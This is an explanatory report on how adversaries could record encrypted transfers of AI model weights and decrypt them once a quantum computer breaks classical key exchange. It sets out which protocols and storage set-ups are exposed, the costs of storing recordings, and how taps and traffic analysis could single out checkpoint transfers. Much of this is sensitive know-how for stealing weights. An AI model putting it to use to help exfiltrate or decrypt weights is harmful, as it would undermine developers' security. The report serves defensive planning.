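# Post-quantum cryptography and the risk that recorded AI model weights are decrypted later

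## What does it mean to harvest encrypted weights now and decrypt them later?

In a harvest now, decrypt later (HNDL) attack, an adversary records encrypted data and keeps it until a quantum computer can break the key exchange that protected it. The usual examples are data that must stay confidential for many years; Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* gives medical records and government secrets. The weights of frontier AI models are a newer example. Developers send them between data centres over encrypted links and keep encrypted copies in storage, and much of that encryption begins with a step that a large quantum computer could undo. The main remedy is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a set of replacement methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum ones.

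### Model weights, and why a copy is enough

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and again at the end. Some checkpoints also include the extra data needed to resume training.

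Running the model means turning a user's input into numbers and putting them through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions with the weights. The expensive work is finished by then. RAND attributes the value of weights to the developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief who has the file pays for none of it. The thief still needs suitable chips and the software that specifies how the model's layers fit together, but that software is tiny compared with the weights and often follows published designs. The developer also can't cancel a stolen copy the way a company can cancel a stolen password, so the copy keeps working.

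### How two data centres agree on a key

Large transfers rely mainly on symmetric encryption, in which the sender scrambles the file with a secret key and the receiver unscrambles it with the same key. AES-256, the common choice, uses a 256-bit key and is fast enough for files of many terabytes. The hard part is getting the same key to both ends when someone may be listening on the line.

Public-key cryptography solves this by letting two parties who share no secret agree on one, even if others can read their messages. They do this in the key exchange, the opening step of the connection. The oldest method, Diffie–Hellman, is easy to follow with small numbers. Suppose the machines at sites A and B both use the public numbers 5 and 23.

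- Site A generates a secret number, 7. It computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
- Site B generates a secret number, 3. It computes 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
- Site A raises the 10 it received to the power 7, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14. Site B raises the 17 it received to the power 3, divides by 23 and also gets 14.

Both ends now have the number 14, which was never sent. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10, and to find 14 must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem. With a modulus of 23, it takes a minute on paper. With the much larger numbers used in practice, no known method lets an ordinary computer solve it in a useful time. Most current connections use elliptic curves, where points on a curve replace the remainders, but the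 logic is the same. Each end then uses a fixed, public procedure to derive the AES key from the shared number. The procedure involves no other secret, so anyone who learns the shared number and has recorded the opening messages can derive the key too.

In RSA, the other well-known public-key method, the server publishes a public key. The client picks a random secret, encrypts it with that key and sends it to the server. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into its two primes.

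TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic and many links between servers, allowed RSA key exchange up to version 1.2. The server's private key stayed the same for long periods, so anyone who stole it could decrypt every recorded session that had relied on it. Diffie–Hellman with temporary keys avoids this because the two machines generate new secrets for each session and delete them afterwards. This provides forward secrecy, which means that a server's stolen long-term key can't be used to decrypt past sessions. TLS 1.3, the current version, removed RSA key exchange.

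Forward secrecy helps less against a quantum computer. In *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) point out that it forces the attacker to break one key per session instead of one key for the whole archive. The attack is still possible because, although the temporary secrets are gone, the recording contains the values computed from them (the 17 and the 10 above).

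### What a quantum computer would break

A quantum computer calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. This has no known advantage for most tasks, but it greatly reduces the number of steps for a few. Two quantum algorithms are relevant here.

Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, finds the hidden period of a repeating function. Factoring and the discrete logarithm can both be reduced to this problem, so the algorithm breaks RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. Longer keys help only modestly, because the algorithm's running time on a quantum computer grows polynomially with key length. The running time of the best known attacks on an ordinary computer grows much faster, which is why these methods are safe today.

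Grover's algorithm speeds up blind search, including the search for a symmetric key. It needs roughly the square root of the number of tries an ordinary search would take, which effectively halves the key length. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) gives the effective security of AES-128 as falling from 128 bits to 64, and that of RSA and elliptic curves as falling to zero. By the same halving, AES-256 keeps 128 bits. Searching 2¹²⁸ steps at a billion steps a second would take about 10²² years, so AES-256 is, for practical purposes, safe from this attack.

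An adversary who breaks the key exchange gets the AES key and can decrypt the weights however strong AES is, so they have no reason to attack the cipher itself.

A machine that could do this is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). The NSA (2022), the American signals intelligence agency, describes it as a computer with the potential to break the public-key systems in use today. There is no public evidence that anyone has built one, and the expert surveys that Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite place its arrival between 2030 and 2040.

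### One transfer, start to finish

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at site A and sends the checkpoint to site B, where the model will answer customers' requests. The two sites open a TLS 1.3 connection, use an elliptic-curve key exchange to derive an AES-256 key, and transfer the file encrypted with that key.

The first stage is recording. An adversary taps the fibre and copies everything that passes. The recording must include the start of the connection, which contains the two public values from the key exchange. With the most common curve, each value is only 32 bytes. Without them, the rest of the recording is nearly useless even to someone with a CRQC, who would have to attack AES-256 directly. Recording requires no codebreaking. According to Blanco-Romero and colleagues, a passive tap also raises no alerts and leaves no forensic trace, so the developer may never learn of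 it.

An attacker must also gain access to the link to record its traffic, and researchers differ on how hard this is. Mothukuri and Parizi say nation states "trivially" meet the requirements for network position and storage, but Blanco-Romero and colleagues call sustained access a substantial prerequisite and leave its cost out of their model. The second view seems more accurate for a link between two of a developer's own sites, since that traffic may never cross the public internet.

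Officials say that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic. Earlier joint guidance from American agencies, summarised by Mothukuri and Parizi, warned only that adversaries may be targeting critical infrastructure in this way. In December 2026 the NSA said that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", a statement quoted in Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) and in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA was advising operators of national security systems, so its statement does not establish whether anyone is recording model weights.

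The adversary then stores the ciphertext while waiting for a way to decrypt it. Good ciphertext looks like random noise, so the adversary can't compress it and has to keep every byte. Blanco-Romero and colleagues consider the cost of the disks or tape trivial for a state.

Decryption is the last stage, and it needs a CRQC only to compute the temporary private keys from the recorded public values. Blanco-Romero and colleagues simulated that step by modifying standard encryption software to log those keys. Their attack program received only the captured packets and the logged keys. From these it rebuilt the session's secrets, which matched the true ones byte for byte, and an ordinary network-analysis tool then decrypted the data. The experiment ran on a single machine with no real network or quantum hardware, so it did not test how hard interception or the quantum step would be, but it showed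 that the rest of the decryption is routine computing. In the example above, the CRQC turns one 32-byte public value back into its secret, and conventional servers do everything else, including writing out the finished checkpoint.

All this assumes that no ordinary computer can break the key exchange first, which remains the standard view. On 2 December 2026, however, the White House cyber office and two security agencies disclosed in *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not identify the cryptography, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Still, if a non-quantum attack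 on the key exchange arrives first, anyone holding recorded traffic could use it to decrypt that traffic.

### Why later migration does not help, and Mosca's inequality

If the developer switches the link to a post-quantum key exchange next year, all later transfers will be safe from this attack as long as the new method isn't broken. The switch won't protect the recording made this year, because it contains the old key exchange and the adversary already holds it. Changing the keys or deleting them at both ends won't help either, because the adversary can later compute the original key from the recording.

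A defender therefore has to finish migrating well before a CRQC exists, and how long before depends on how long the data must stay secret. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to provide long-term confidentiality need to migrate even earlier than others. The rule that bears his name uses three quantities:

- X, the number of years the data must stay secret
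- Y, the number of years that migration will take
- Z, the number of years until a CRQC exists

Data is exposed when X + Y > Z.

If a secret has to hold for 25 years (X), migration takes 10 years (Y) and a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arrives in 15 years (Z), then X + Y is 35, which exceeds Z by 20. Ten years is a short migration, since Help Net Security reports that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to the American standards agency NIST. Fifteen years is roughly when the chance of a CRQC reaches 50% in the surveys cited by Blanco-Romero and colleagues.

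Those 20 years apply to a document sent on the last day before migration ends. It is sent in year 10 and must stay secret until year 35, but a machine that can decrypt the recording exists from year 15 onwards. A document sent today is exposed for less time, from year 15 to year 25. With these figures, even an overnight migration would come too late to protect it, because X is larger than Z. Faster migration would still be worthwhile, because each year saved keeps a year's worth of new documents out of the archive. With the same Y and Z, data escapes exposure entirely only if it can safely become public within five years of being sent.

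The inequality is a rough tool, partly because it treats Z as a known date rather than a range of dates with different probabilities. Blanco-Romero and colleagues also object that it gives only a yes or no and ignores the resources an attack requires. An adversary who must run a separate quantum computation for each session will not decrypt the whole archive, and "exposed" in Mosca's sense means only that someone could read the data. X is the least familiar term for model weights, because a model loses value as better ones appear.

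### Theft that needs no quantum computer

Most ways to steal a model don't involve recording encrypted weights and decrypting them later. RAND's report counts 38 attack vectors, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's digest of the same report, lists running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials among its nine categories. An intruder who gets into site B with an administrator's stolen password, or an employee with the right access, can copy the weights after the receiving machine has decrypted them. Neither has to break a key exchange, so a post-quantum one would not slow them down.

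An adversary who can break into the servers also gets the model immediately, while it is still near the frontier, and so has little reason to wait ten or fifteen years to decrypt a recording. HNDL makes more sense for an adversary who can tap the cable but can't get into the machines at either end, or who thinks a break-in is too likely to be noticed.

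## Which parts of the encryption around model weights could a quantum computer break?

A careful developer encrypts a checkpoint with AES in transit and on disk, so an adversary who taps a cable or copies a disk gets AES ciphertext. Whether a CRQC would help them read it depends on how the AES key was created and shared. If two machines agreed on the key by Diffie–Hellman, or one sent it to the other encrypted with RSA, Shor's algorithm can recover it from the recorded messages. If a machine generated the key at random and sent it only under symmetric encryption, there is no factoring or discrete logarithm problem for Shor's algorithm to solve, and the adversary has to attack AES itself.

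Finding the exposed parts requires tracing each key back to its origin. Suppose the training cluster at site A uploads a one-terabyte checkpoint to a storage service, which keeps it. The developer later copies the checkpoint to site B, and finally a serving partner (another company that runs the model for its own customers) receives a copy. Real set-ups will differ in detail.

### The upload to storage

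Storage services normally accept uploads over TLS. In TLS 1.3, the two machines use an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a shared number, Z. A fixed chain of hash computations turns Z and the opening messages into four traffic secrets, one per direction for the rest of the handshake and one per direction for the data. The machines derive the AES keys from these secrets.

Blanco-Romero and colleagues simulated the attack separately on four protocols, using logged private keys in place of a quantum computer's output. They used patched versions of OpenSSL and OpenSSH, two of the most common encryption programs. For TLS 1.3, their program computed Z from one logged key and worked through the chain to derive all four traffic secrets, which matched the true ones.

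In TLS 1.3, a client and server that have connected before can resume using a key derived from their earlier session and skip the new Diffie–Hellman exchange. In a test, a program recovered that key from the earlier session and used it to compute the secret protecting the first data of the resumed one. A single quantum computation would therefore open the original session and every later one that resumed from it in this way. This could matter for large uploads, because transfer programs often split a big file across many connections. If those connections resume without a fresh exchange, they all depend on one secret. TLS 1.3 also has a resumption mode that includes a fresh exchange, and an adversary would have to break each of those sessions separately.

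QUIC, a newer protocol that carries the TLS 1.3 handshake inside its own packets, encrypts even the opening messages, but it derives the key from a connection number that anyone watching the traffic can read. The attack program decrypted these messages first and then proceeded exactly as for TLS 1.3.

For TLS 1.2, the researchers tested the old RSA mode, and their program decrypted the session once it had the server's long-term private key. This is the worst case for the defender because the same key can decrypt every session that relied on it. TLS 1.2 can also use temporary Diffie–Hellman keys. Blanco-Romero and colleagues class that mode as exposed one session at a time, like TLS 1.3, but they did not test their attack on it.

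TLS servers also use public-key signatures to prove their identity. Shor's algorithm breaks those too, but that doesn't help someone who holds only a recording. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) point out in the NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that authentication only has to be secure when it takes place. A signature forged in 2038 can't change who was at the other end of a connection in 2026. The key exchange is therefore the part of the handshake that matters for HNDL.

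If a recorded connection used a hybrid key exchange, which combines a classical method with a post-quantum one, the adversary would have to break both. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) lists broad adoption of hybrids for TLS 1.3, some for SSH and IPsec, and none for TLS 1.2. The post-quantum method is usually ML-KEM. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, but the attack falls far short of breaking it, according to the independent reviewers cited in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The rest of this section assumes classical key exchange unless otherwise noted.

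### The stored copy

Once the checkpoint arrives, the storage service removes the TLS encryption and applies its own. It generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the file with it. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, and stores the result, often next to the file. The wrapping key stays in a key management service or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts without releasing its keys. To read the file, the service has the data key unwrapped and uses it to decrypt the file. Having two keys lets the developer replace the wrapping key without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights.

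In the simplest arrangement, the wrapping key is also an AES key. An adversary who copies the whole disk then has the file and the wrapped data key, both encrypted with AES-256. Neither layer uses a public key, so Shor's algorithm doesn't help. Moody and colleagues include key wrapping in their list of symmetric methods and don't expect the post-quantum migration to replace any of them.

The other arrangement wraps the data key with RSA or an elliptic-curve method. A training cluster that holds only the public key can then write encrypted backups without being able to read them, so an intruder on the cluster can't open old backups either. But a CRQC could compute the private key from the public one, which would let an attacker unwrap the data key and decrypt the file. The attacker could then use the same private key to decrypt every other file whose data key the developer had wrapped under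 that public key, with no further quantum work. The RSA mode of TLS 1.2 has the same serious weakness.

The adversary needs the wrapped data key for this. If the service keeps wrapped keys in a separate database and the adversary copied only the file, they have AES-256 ciphertext but no wrapped key to attack. Files that carry their own wrapped key in a header are easier to manage, but anyone who steals one gets both the ciphertext and the wrapped key.

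Wrapping the data key with a symmetric cipher such as AES does not fully protect it from a quantum computer, because a key management service may send the unwrapped key to another machine over TLS. An adversary who recorded that connection and also copied the stored file could use a CRQC to decrypt the connection, read the 32-byte data key and decrypt the file. This attack requires access to two places, and the key probably travels over an internal network, so it seems much harder than tapping a long-distance link.

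### How much Grover's algorithm helps against AES

If no public-key method is involved, the adversary's remaining quantum option is to search for the AES key with Grover's algorithm. For a cipher with N possible keys, the algorithm needs about (π/4) × √N steps, and each step is a full AES computation on the quantum computer. AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ keys, so the search takes about (π/4) × 2¹²⁸ steps, or 2.7 × 10³⁸.

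The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another. Valsorda bases his argument in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* on this limit, citing Christof Zalka's 1997 proof that the best way to use several quantum computers is to divide the keys among them. If k machines split N possible keys, each searches N/k keys in about √(N/k) steps, so the search is only √k times faster than on one machine. A hundred quantum computers would therefore finish ten times sooner than one, whereas a hundred ordinary computers searching by brute force would finish a hundred times sooner than one.

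Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, works out what this means for AES-128 on assumptions that favour the attacker. He supposes a quantum computer that performs one gate (an elementary operation) per microsecond and runs for ten years without a fault, which allows about 2⁴⁸ gates in a row. The most efficient published circuit for each step of the AES-128 search is 232 gates deep, so one machine completes about 1.2 trillion steps in ten years. The full search needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, which is 12 million times as many. Because k machines speed up the search by a factor of only √k, the attacker needs the square of 12 million, or about 140 trillion machines, each with 724 logical (error-corrected) qubits.

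By the same formula, a ten-year search for an AES-256 key would take about 5 × 10⁵² machines, more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. This estimate assumes the AES-128 circuit, which understates the work because AES-256 has more rounds.

These figures matter more for AES-128 than for AES-256. The halving rule, which leaves AES-128 with 64 bits of security, gives the right number of steps for a Grover search. But the comparison with an ordinary 64-bit key is misleading, because an ordinary key search can be split among many processors far more efficiently than a Grover search can. In Valsorda's example, an ordinary search that would take one processor nearly 3,000 years takes 65,536 processors about 16 days. The same number of quantum computers would speed up a Grover search by a factor of only 256.

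Standards bodies agree with Valsorda that AES-128 is still suitable for use. He quotes NIST's statement that it "will remain secure for decades to come" and notes that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security still recommends it for new systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST kept this position in the final version of its transition plan in October 2026. NIST ranks post-quantum security in five categories, and it believes that its approved symmetric methods reach at least the lowest category if they offer at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. The NSA requires 256-bit keys for national security systems, but Valsorda interprets this as a preference for one high security level throughout. Quantum computers therefore give a developer whose links use AES-128 little reason to change the cipher, and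 the key exchange is the more important thing to check.

All of this assumes that nobody finds a new weakness in AES itself, and NIST states the same condition. The American agencies' December 2026 announcement about AI discoveries in cryptography did not name the affected methods. NIST's response the next day, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, was to speed up the move away from quantum-vulnerable algorithms and to reassess how long they can still give adequate protection. Those algorithms are public-key methods, which suggests but does not prove that AES was not the concern.

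### The copy to site B

Engineers often move files between servers over SSH, a protocol for remote login and file transfer. An SSH session begins with a temporary Diffie–Hellman exchange much like the one in TLS 1.3, and the testbed gave the same result. Blanco-Romero and colleagues' program correctly derived all six of the session's symmetric keys from one logged key.

SSH and TLS both need to change keys while transferring a file this size, but the key change works differently in each. The TLS 1.3 specification limits one AES key, in the usual mode, to about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 GB, so a terabyte sent over a single connection needs at least two key changes.

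TLS 1.3 makes the change with a message called KeyUpdate. Each end puts its current traffic secret through a public one-way function and uses the output as the next secret:

- s₁ = F(s₀)
- s₂ = F(s₁)

F is one-way, so someone who steals s₂ from a server's memory can't work back to s₀ and read the earlier traffic. But a quantum attacker who recovers Z from the handshake can compute s₀ and then apply F as many times as the two machines did. The updates use no new random numbers, so a thousand of them would add a thousand quick hash computations and no quantum work. QUIC's key update works the same way.

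When SSH rekeys, the two machines run a complete new Diffie–Hellman exchange inside the existing connection. They generate new temporary secrets and arrive at a new shared number, which can't be computed from the old one. An adversary with a quantum computer could still, in principle, decrypt every part of the transfer, but would need a separate quantum computation for each exchange. The adversary would also have to break the exchanges in order, because the new public values travel under the old encryption.

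To get the same effect in TLS 1.3 today, the machines have to open a new connection with a fresh exchange for each part of the file. Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains these protocols, would let both TLS 1.3 and QUIC run a fresh exchange in the middle of a connection. Blanco-Romero and colleagues say deployment has not begun.

A developer may also encrypt all traffic on the link between two sites. IPsec does this for internet packets, usually between two gateways. The gateways agree on keys using the IKEv2 protocol, which starts with Diffie–Hellman. They then prove their identities to each other with certificates or a pre-shared key, a secret that administrators have already installed at both ends.

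In standard IKEv2, a pre-shared key doesn't protect an IPsec link from a quantum computer, because it only authenticates the gateways. The encryption keys still come from Diffie–Hellman. An extension, RFC 8784, mixes an additional pre-shared key into their calculation, so solving the Diffie–Hellman exchange is no longer enough to derive the keys that protect the traffic. IPsec also changes keys periodically, and administrators can choose whether each change includes a new Diffie–Hellman exchange. If it does, the change works like an SSH rekey; otherwise the new keys are derived from existing secrets, as with KeyUpdate.

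MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between neighbouring devices, such as the switches at the two ends of a fibre. With a pre-shared key, administrators install the same long secret on both devices. One device then generates a random session key, encrypts it with AES under a key derived from that secret, and sends it to the other. This process uses no public-key cryptography, so an attacker can't use Shor's algorithm to decrypt a recording. Alternatively, the devices can authenticate with certificates through a TLS handshake and derive the shared secret from it. If the handshake uses classical key exchange, a quantum computer could recover that secret from a recording of the handshake.

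Pre-shared keys have their own weaknesses. The secret has to be random, because an ordinary computer can guess a short passphrase. If an administrator installs it through an SSH session, which relies on public-key cryptography, anyone who recorded the session can later recover the secret with a quantum computer. A MACsec link with a fixed secret resists quantum attacks but lacks forward secrecy, so a thief who steals the secret from a switch can decrypt old recordings without a quantum computer.

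The layers often overlap, with a TLS or SSH transfer running inside an IPsec or MACsec link. The adversary has to break the outermost layer at the point of the tap first. If that layer is MACsec with a good pre-shared key, the adversary can't get to the TLS handshake inside. But MACsec protects only the hop between two devices, and each device decrypts the traffic before passing it on, so a tap behind a switch would capture the TLS session without MACsec's protection.

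### The copy for a serving partner

Public-key methods are hardest to avoid on the last hop, which goes from one company to another. An employee can install a shared secret at two of a developer's own sites, but two companies often start without one, which is the problem public-key cryptography was invented to solve.

If the partner downloads the checkpoint over TLS, the exposure is the same as for the upload. The developer may instead encrypt the file to the partner's public key before sending it. With formats such as S/MIME and OpenPGP, a random data key encrypts the file, and the recipient's RSA or elliptic-curve key wraps the data key. The encrypted weights and the wrapped key are stored in a single package, which an adversary could take from the line, a staging server or a forgotten backup and later decrypt with a quantum computer. Moody and colleagues say that S/MIME is open to HNDL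 for the same reason as other uses of encryption for confidentiality.

Some developers may prefer to keep control of the data key and release it only to a partner's machine that has proved it is running approved software. This is a sensible defence against theft at the partner's end. But such schemes commonly encrypt the released key to a temporary public key that the machine generates, so the release message needs the same scrutiny as a key exchange. The developer can avoid this problem by delivering a symmetric wrapping key in person, inside a hardware module. This is slow, but a checkpoint of any size needs only one wrapping key.

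### Are encrypted checkpoints in cloud storage generally open to HNDL?

Descriptions of the threat often don't distinguish between data sent over a link and data stored on a disk. Moody and colleagues write in their introduction that "encrypted data remains at risk" from harvesting, and Help Net Security similarly says that attackers could collect encrypted data now and read it later. A reader could reasonably conclude that a future quantum computer could decrypt every encrypted checkpoint in a cloud account.

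That conclusion is too broad for stored files, because NIST expects in its draft that AES and symmetric key wrapping will stay in use. No known quantum attack could succeed against a checkpoint encrypted with AES-256 whose data key is wrapped with another AES-256 key. The checkpoint becomes exposed if the data key was wrapped with RSA or elliptic curves and the thief has the wrapped key, or if either key was sent over a recorded connection that relied on public-key cryptography. Cloud services offer both kinds of wrapping, so whether a given checkpoint is exposed depends on its configuration.

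An adversary planning to use a quantum computer would do better to target model weights in transit than in storage. Weights stored safely under a symmetric wrapping key probably reached the storage service over a TLS connection. If that connection used a classical key exchange, an adversary who recorded the upload could decrypt it later without needing the stored copy. The table lists the exposure at each step.

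| Step | How the key is set up | Exposed to Shor's algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload over TLS 1.3 or QUIC | Temporary elliptic-curve exchange | Yes, session by session; KeyUpdate adds no protection |
| Upload over resumed TLS 1.3 with no new exchange | Key derived from an earlier session | Yes, together with the earlier session |
| Upload over TLS 1.2 in RSA mode | Server's long-term RSA key | Yes; one private key opens every session that used it |
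| Storage with an AES wrapping key | Random data key under a symmetric key | No, unless one of the keys also crossed a recorded public-key link |
| Storage with an RSA or elliptic-curve wrapping key | Random data key under a public key | Yes, if the thief also has the wrapped data key |
| Copy to site B over SSH | Temporary Diffie–Hellman exchange, repeated at each rekey | Yes, but each stretch needs its own quantum computation |
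| Copy to site B over IPsec with standard IKEv2 | Diffie–Hellman, even where a pre-shared key authenticates the gateways | Yes |
| Copy to site B over IPsec with RFC 8784 | Diffie–Hellman mixed with an additional pre-shared key | No, if the pre-shared key is random and stays secret |
| Copy to site B over MACsec with a pre-shared key | Random session key under a symmetric key | No, on the same conditions |
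| Copy to site B over MACsec with certificates | Secret derived from a TLS handshake | Yes, if the recording includes the handshake |
| File encrypted to a serving partner's public key | Random data key under RSA or elliptic curves | Yes; the file carries its own wrapped key |
| Any link with a hybrid exchange that includes ML-KEM | Classical and post-quantum methods combined | No known practical attack |

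## Could an adversary record and keep a weight transfer?

Storing the recording would cost very little. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, makes a 2 TB file, and sending it encrypted over TLS or SSH adds less than 0.3% to its size. Blanco-Romero and colleagues price storage at $12.16 per terabyte per year, a commercial cloud rate that covers staff, power and backup copies. At that rate, 2 TB costs about $24 a year, or $365 over 15 years. Tape, at their price of $5.25 per terabyte, is a one-time cost of about $11 and can last more than 50 years.

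A checkpoint saved during training is bigger because the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, commonly keeps two running averages for each weight and a more precise copy of the weight itself. Each of these three numbers takes four bytes and the working copy of the weight takes two, so the checkpoint comes to 14 TB. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 TB of working weights but can't separate them from the rest before decrypting. The whole checkpoint still fits on one LTO-9 tape cartridge, which holds 18 TB.

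The table uses the same two prices for larger recordings. The third row applies if a developer copies a full checkpoint to another site every hour for 90 days, and the fourth if a 400 Gbit/s link runs at capacity all year.

| Recording | Size | Cloud storage, per year | Tape, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 TB | $24 | $11 |
| One full training checkpoint | 14 TB | $170 | $74 |
| Hourly checkpoints for 90 days | 30 PB | $368,000 | $159,000 |
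| Everything on a 400 Gbit/s link for a year | 1.6 EB | $19 million | $8.3 million |
| 1% of global traffic for a year | 88 EB | $1.1 billion | $460 million |

The $1.1 billion is Blanco-Romero and colleagues' own estimate, and they consider it affordable for a major state. It covers broadband traffic to and from end users, so recording private links between data centres would cost extra. An adversary interested in one developer needs far less storage, since 88 EB would hold 44 million copies of the 2 TB file. These prices exclude the cost of getting access to the line.

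### Where an adversary could tap the line

A transfer between two sites runs through fibre, the buildings where that fibre is amplified or joined to other cables, and the switches or routers at each end. Someone with access to one of those buildings can fit a splitter, which diverts part of the light to a second receiver. The telecoms company that owns the cable can do this most easily, and a government may be able to compel it to do so. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite Russia's Yarovaya laws, which make internet providers pay for collection.

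The closest precedent is MUSCULAR, a joint programme of the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the two agencies were copying entire data flows from the cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres. Both companies had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fibre for their exclusive use. According to ITPro's *NSA intercepts data from Google and Yahoo servers*, the NSA was believed to have reached the cables and switches outside the United States, through an unnamed telecoms provider. Private fibre keeps traffic off the public internet, but the fibre still passes through other companies' ducts and buildings.

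MUSCULAR differed from HNDL because the agencies could read what they copied. An NSA sketch showed encryption being removed where the public internet met Google's internal network. GCHQ held the traffic in a buffer for three to five days. NSA software unpacked it, kept what analysts wanted and discarded material such as the output of Google's web crawler. An adversary can't sort ciphertext by its contents. Google was already encrypting more of its internal traffic, "especially the links in the slide", according to a company statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NSA Intercepts Links to Google Yahoo Data Centers*.

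The agency's storage was also limited, even though disks were cheap. In an internal briefing note, the NSA (2013) complained that transfers of whole Yahoo mailboxes took up a quarter of MUSCULAR's daily collection, or 15 GB of the 60 GB that one collection system could send to long-term storage each day. Staff proposed to stop forwarding some of the mail older than six months because its intelligence value didn't justify the volume. At 60 GB a day, one 2 TB weight file would have used more than a month's allotment. Capacity has surely grown since then, but a file that nobody can read for a decade would still take up space that could hold material that is useful now.

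Hackers can also copy traffic without touching a cable, by breaking into the routers that carry it. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory backed by agencies from 13 countries, describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers whose activity partly overlaps with that of the group Salt Typhoon. Since at least 2021, they had been compromising routers, including telecoms companies' large backbone routers. They used the routers' own mirroring functions to copy traffic, and collected packets from specific customers' networks. The agencies had seen them use only publicly known vulnerabilities. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* lists Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among Salt Typhoon's victims.

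In the one capture that the advisory describes in detail, the hackers recorded a single login protocol into a 100 MB buffer, probably to get administrators' login details. A 2 TB transfer is 20,000 times larger than that buffer. To record it, they would have had to mirror the traffic to a machine with enough disk space and then move 2 TB out of the network. Moving that much data takes more than four hours at 1 Gbit/s and is much easier to notice than moving a file of passwords.

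Traffic on the public internet can also be misrouted. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement draws traffic through the network that made it. Mothukuri and Parizi describe a 2019 incident that sent European mobile traffic through China Telecom for more than two hours. In a 2020 incident, the Russian carrier Rostelecom drew in traffic for Google, Amazon and others for about an hour. Both may have been configuration errors. An hour is long enough to capture a 2 TB transfer, which takes 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, but only if the detour starts before the connection opens.

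*Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that three Chinese state-owned firms had kept equipment, data-centre space and network ties in the United States. The House report behind the story links these footholds to Salt Typhoon, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026). Equipment in the same building as a developer's switch could make it easier to install a tap on the developer's link, but is not itself a tap.

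Link-layer encryption such as MACsec, with a strong pre-shared key, defeats a tap on the fibre and hides the internet addresses of the machines. The adversary then has to get into a device at one end or steal the keys.

Key theft of this kind has already happened on other networks. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes malware on Cisco controllers that manage the connections between an organisation's sites. The malware extracted keys that protect the traffic on those connections. Anyone who has the right keys and a recording of the traffic can decrypt it immediately. The group behind the malware used infrastructure that overlaps considerably with that of Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state-sponsored group.

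### Picking the transfer out of encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but usually leaves its endpoints, size and timing visible. On a private fibre, the adversary already knows whose traffic it is. On a shared network, the adversary can read the internet addresses and, normally, the server name that the client sends at the start of a TLS connection. The TLS extension Encrypted Client Hello hides that name, but Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that this does little good when the server has its own address, because the address identifies the server just as well.

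Size is a strong clue because the number of parameters normally stays fixed during training, so full checkpoints are all about the same size. Suppose a training site sends out 14 TB at regular intervals for three months and then stops. A week later, 2 TB goes to each of a dozen sites that serve customers. An observer could reasonably guess that the developer has finished a model and will soon release it. The release date would confirm the guess, but by then a buffer like MUSCULAR's would have overwritten the recording, so the adversary has to decide within days what to keep or store much more traffic.

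Datasets and backups can be as large as model weights, so the adversary will sometimes record the wrong transfer. Storing a hundred unwanted 2 TB recordings costs only about $2,400 a year. The mistakes matter more at decryption, when each recording may need its own quantum computation. The adversary can at least discard post-quantum sessions, which a quantum computer won't decrypt. These sessions are identifiable because TLS and SSH negotiate the key exchange in the clear, as Blanco-Romero and colleagues note.

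A developer can make the transfer harder to spot by splitting it into parallel streams, so that no single connection carries 2 TB. An observer who adds up the traffic between the two sites still sees the total. Splitting helps more when the streams take different physical routes, because a tap on one cable then misses part of the file.

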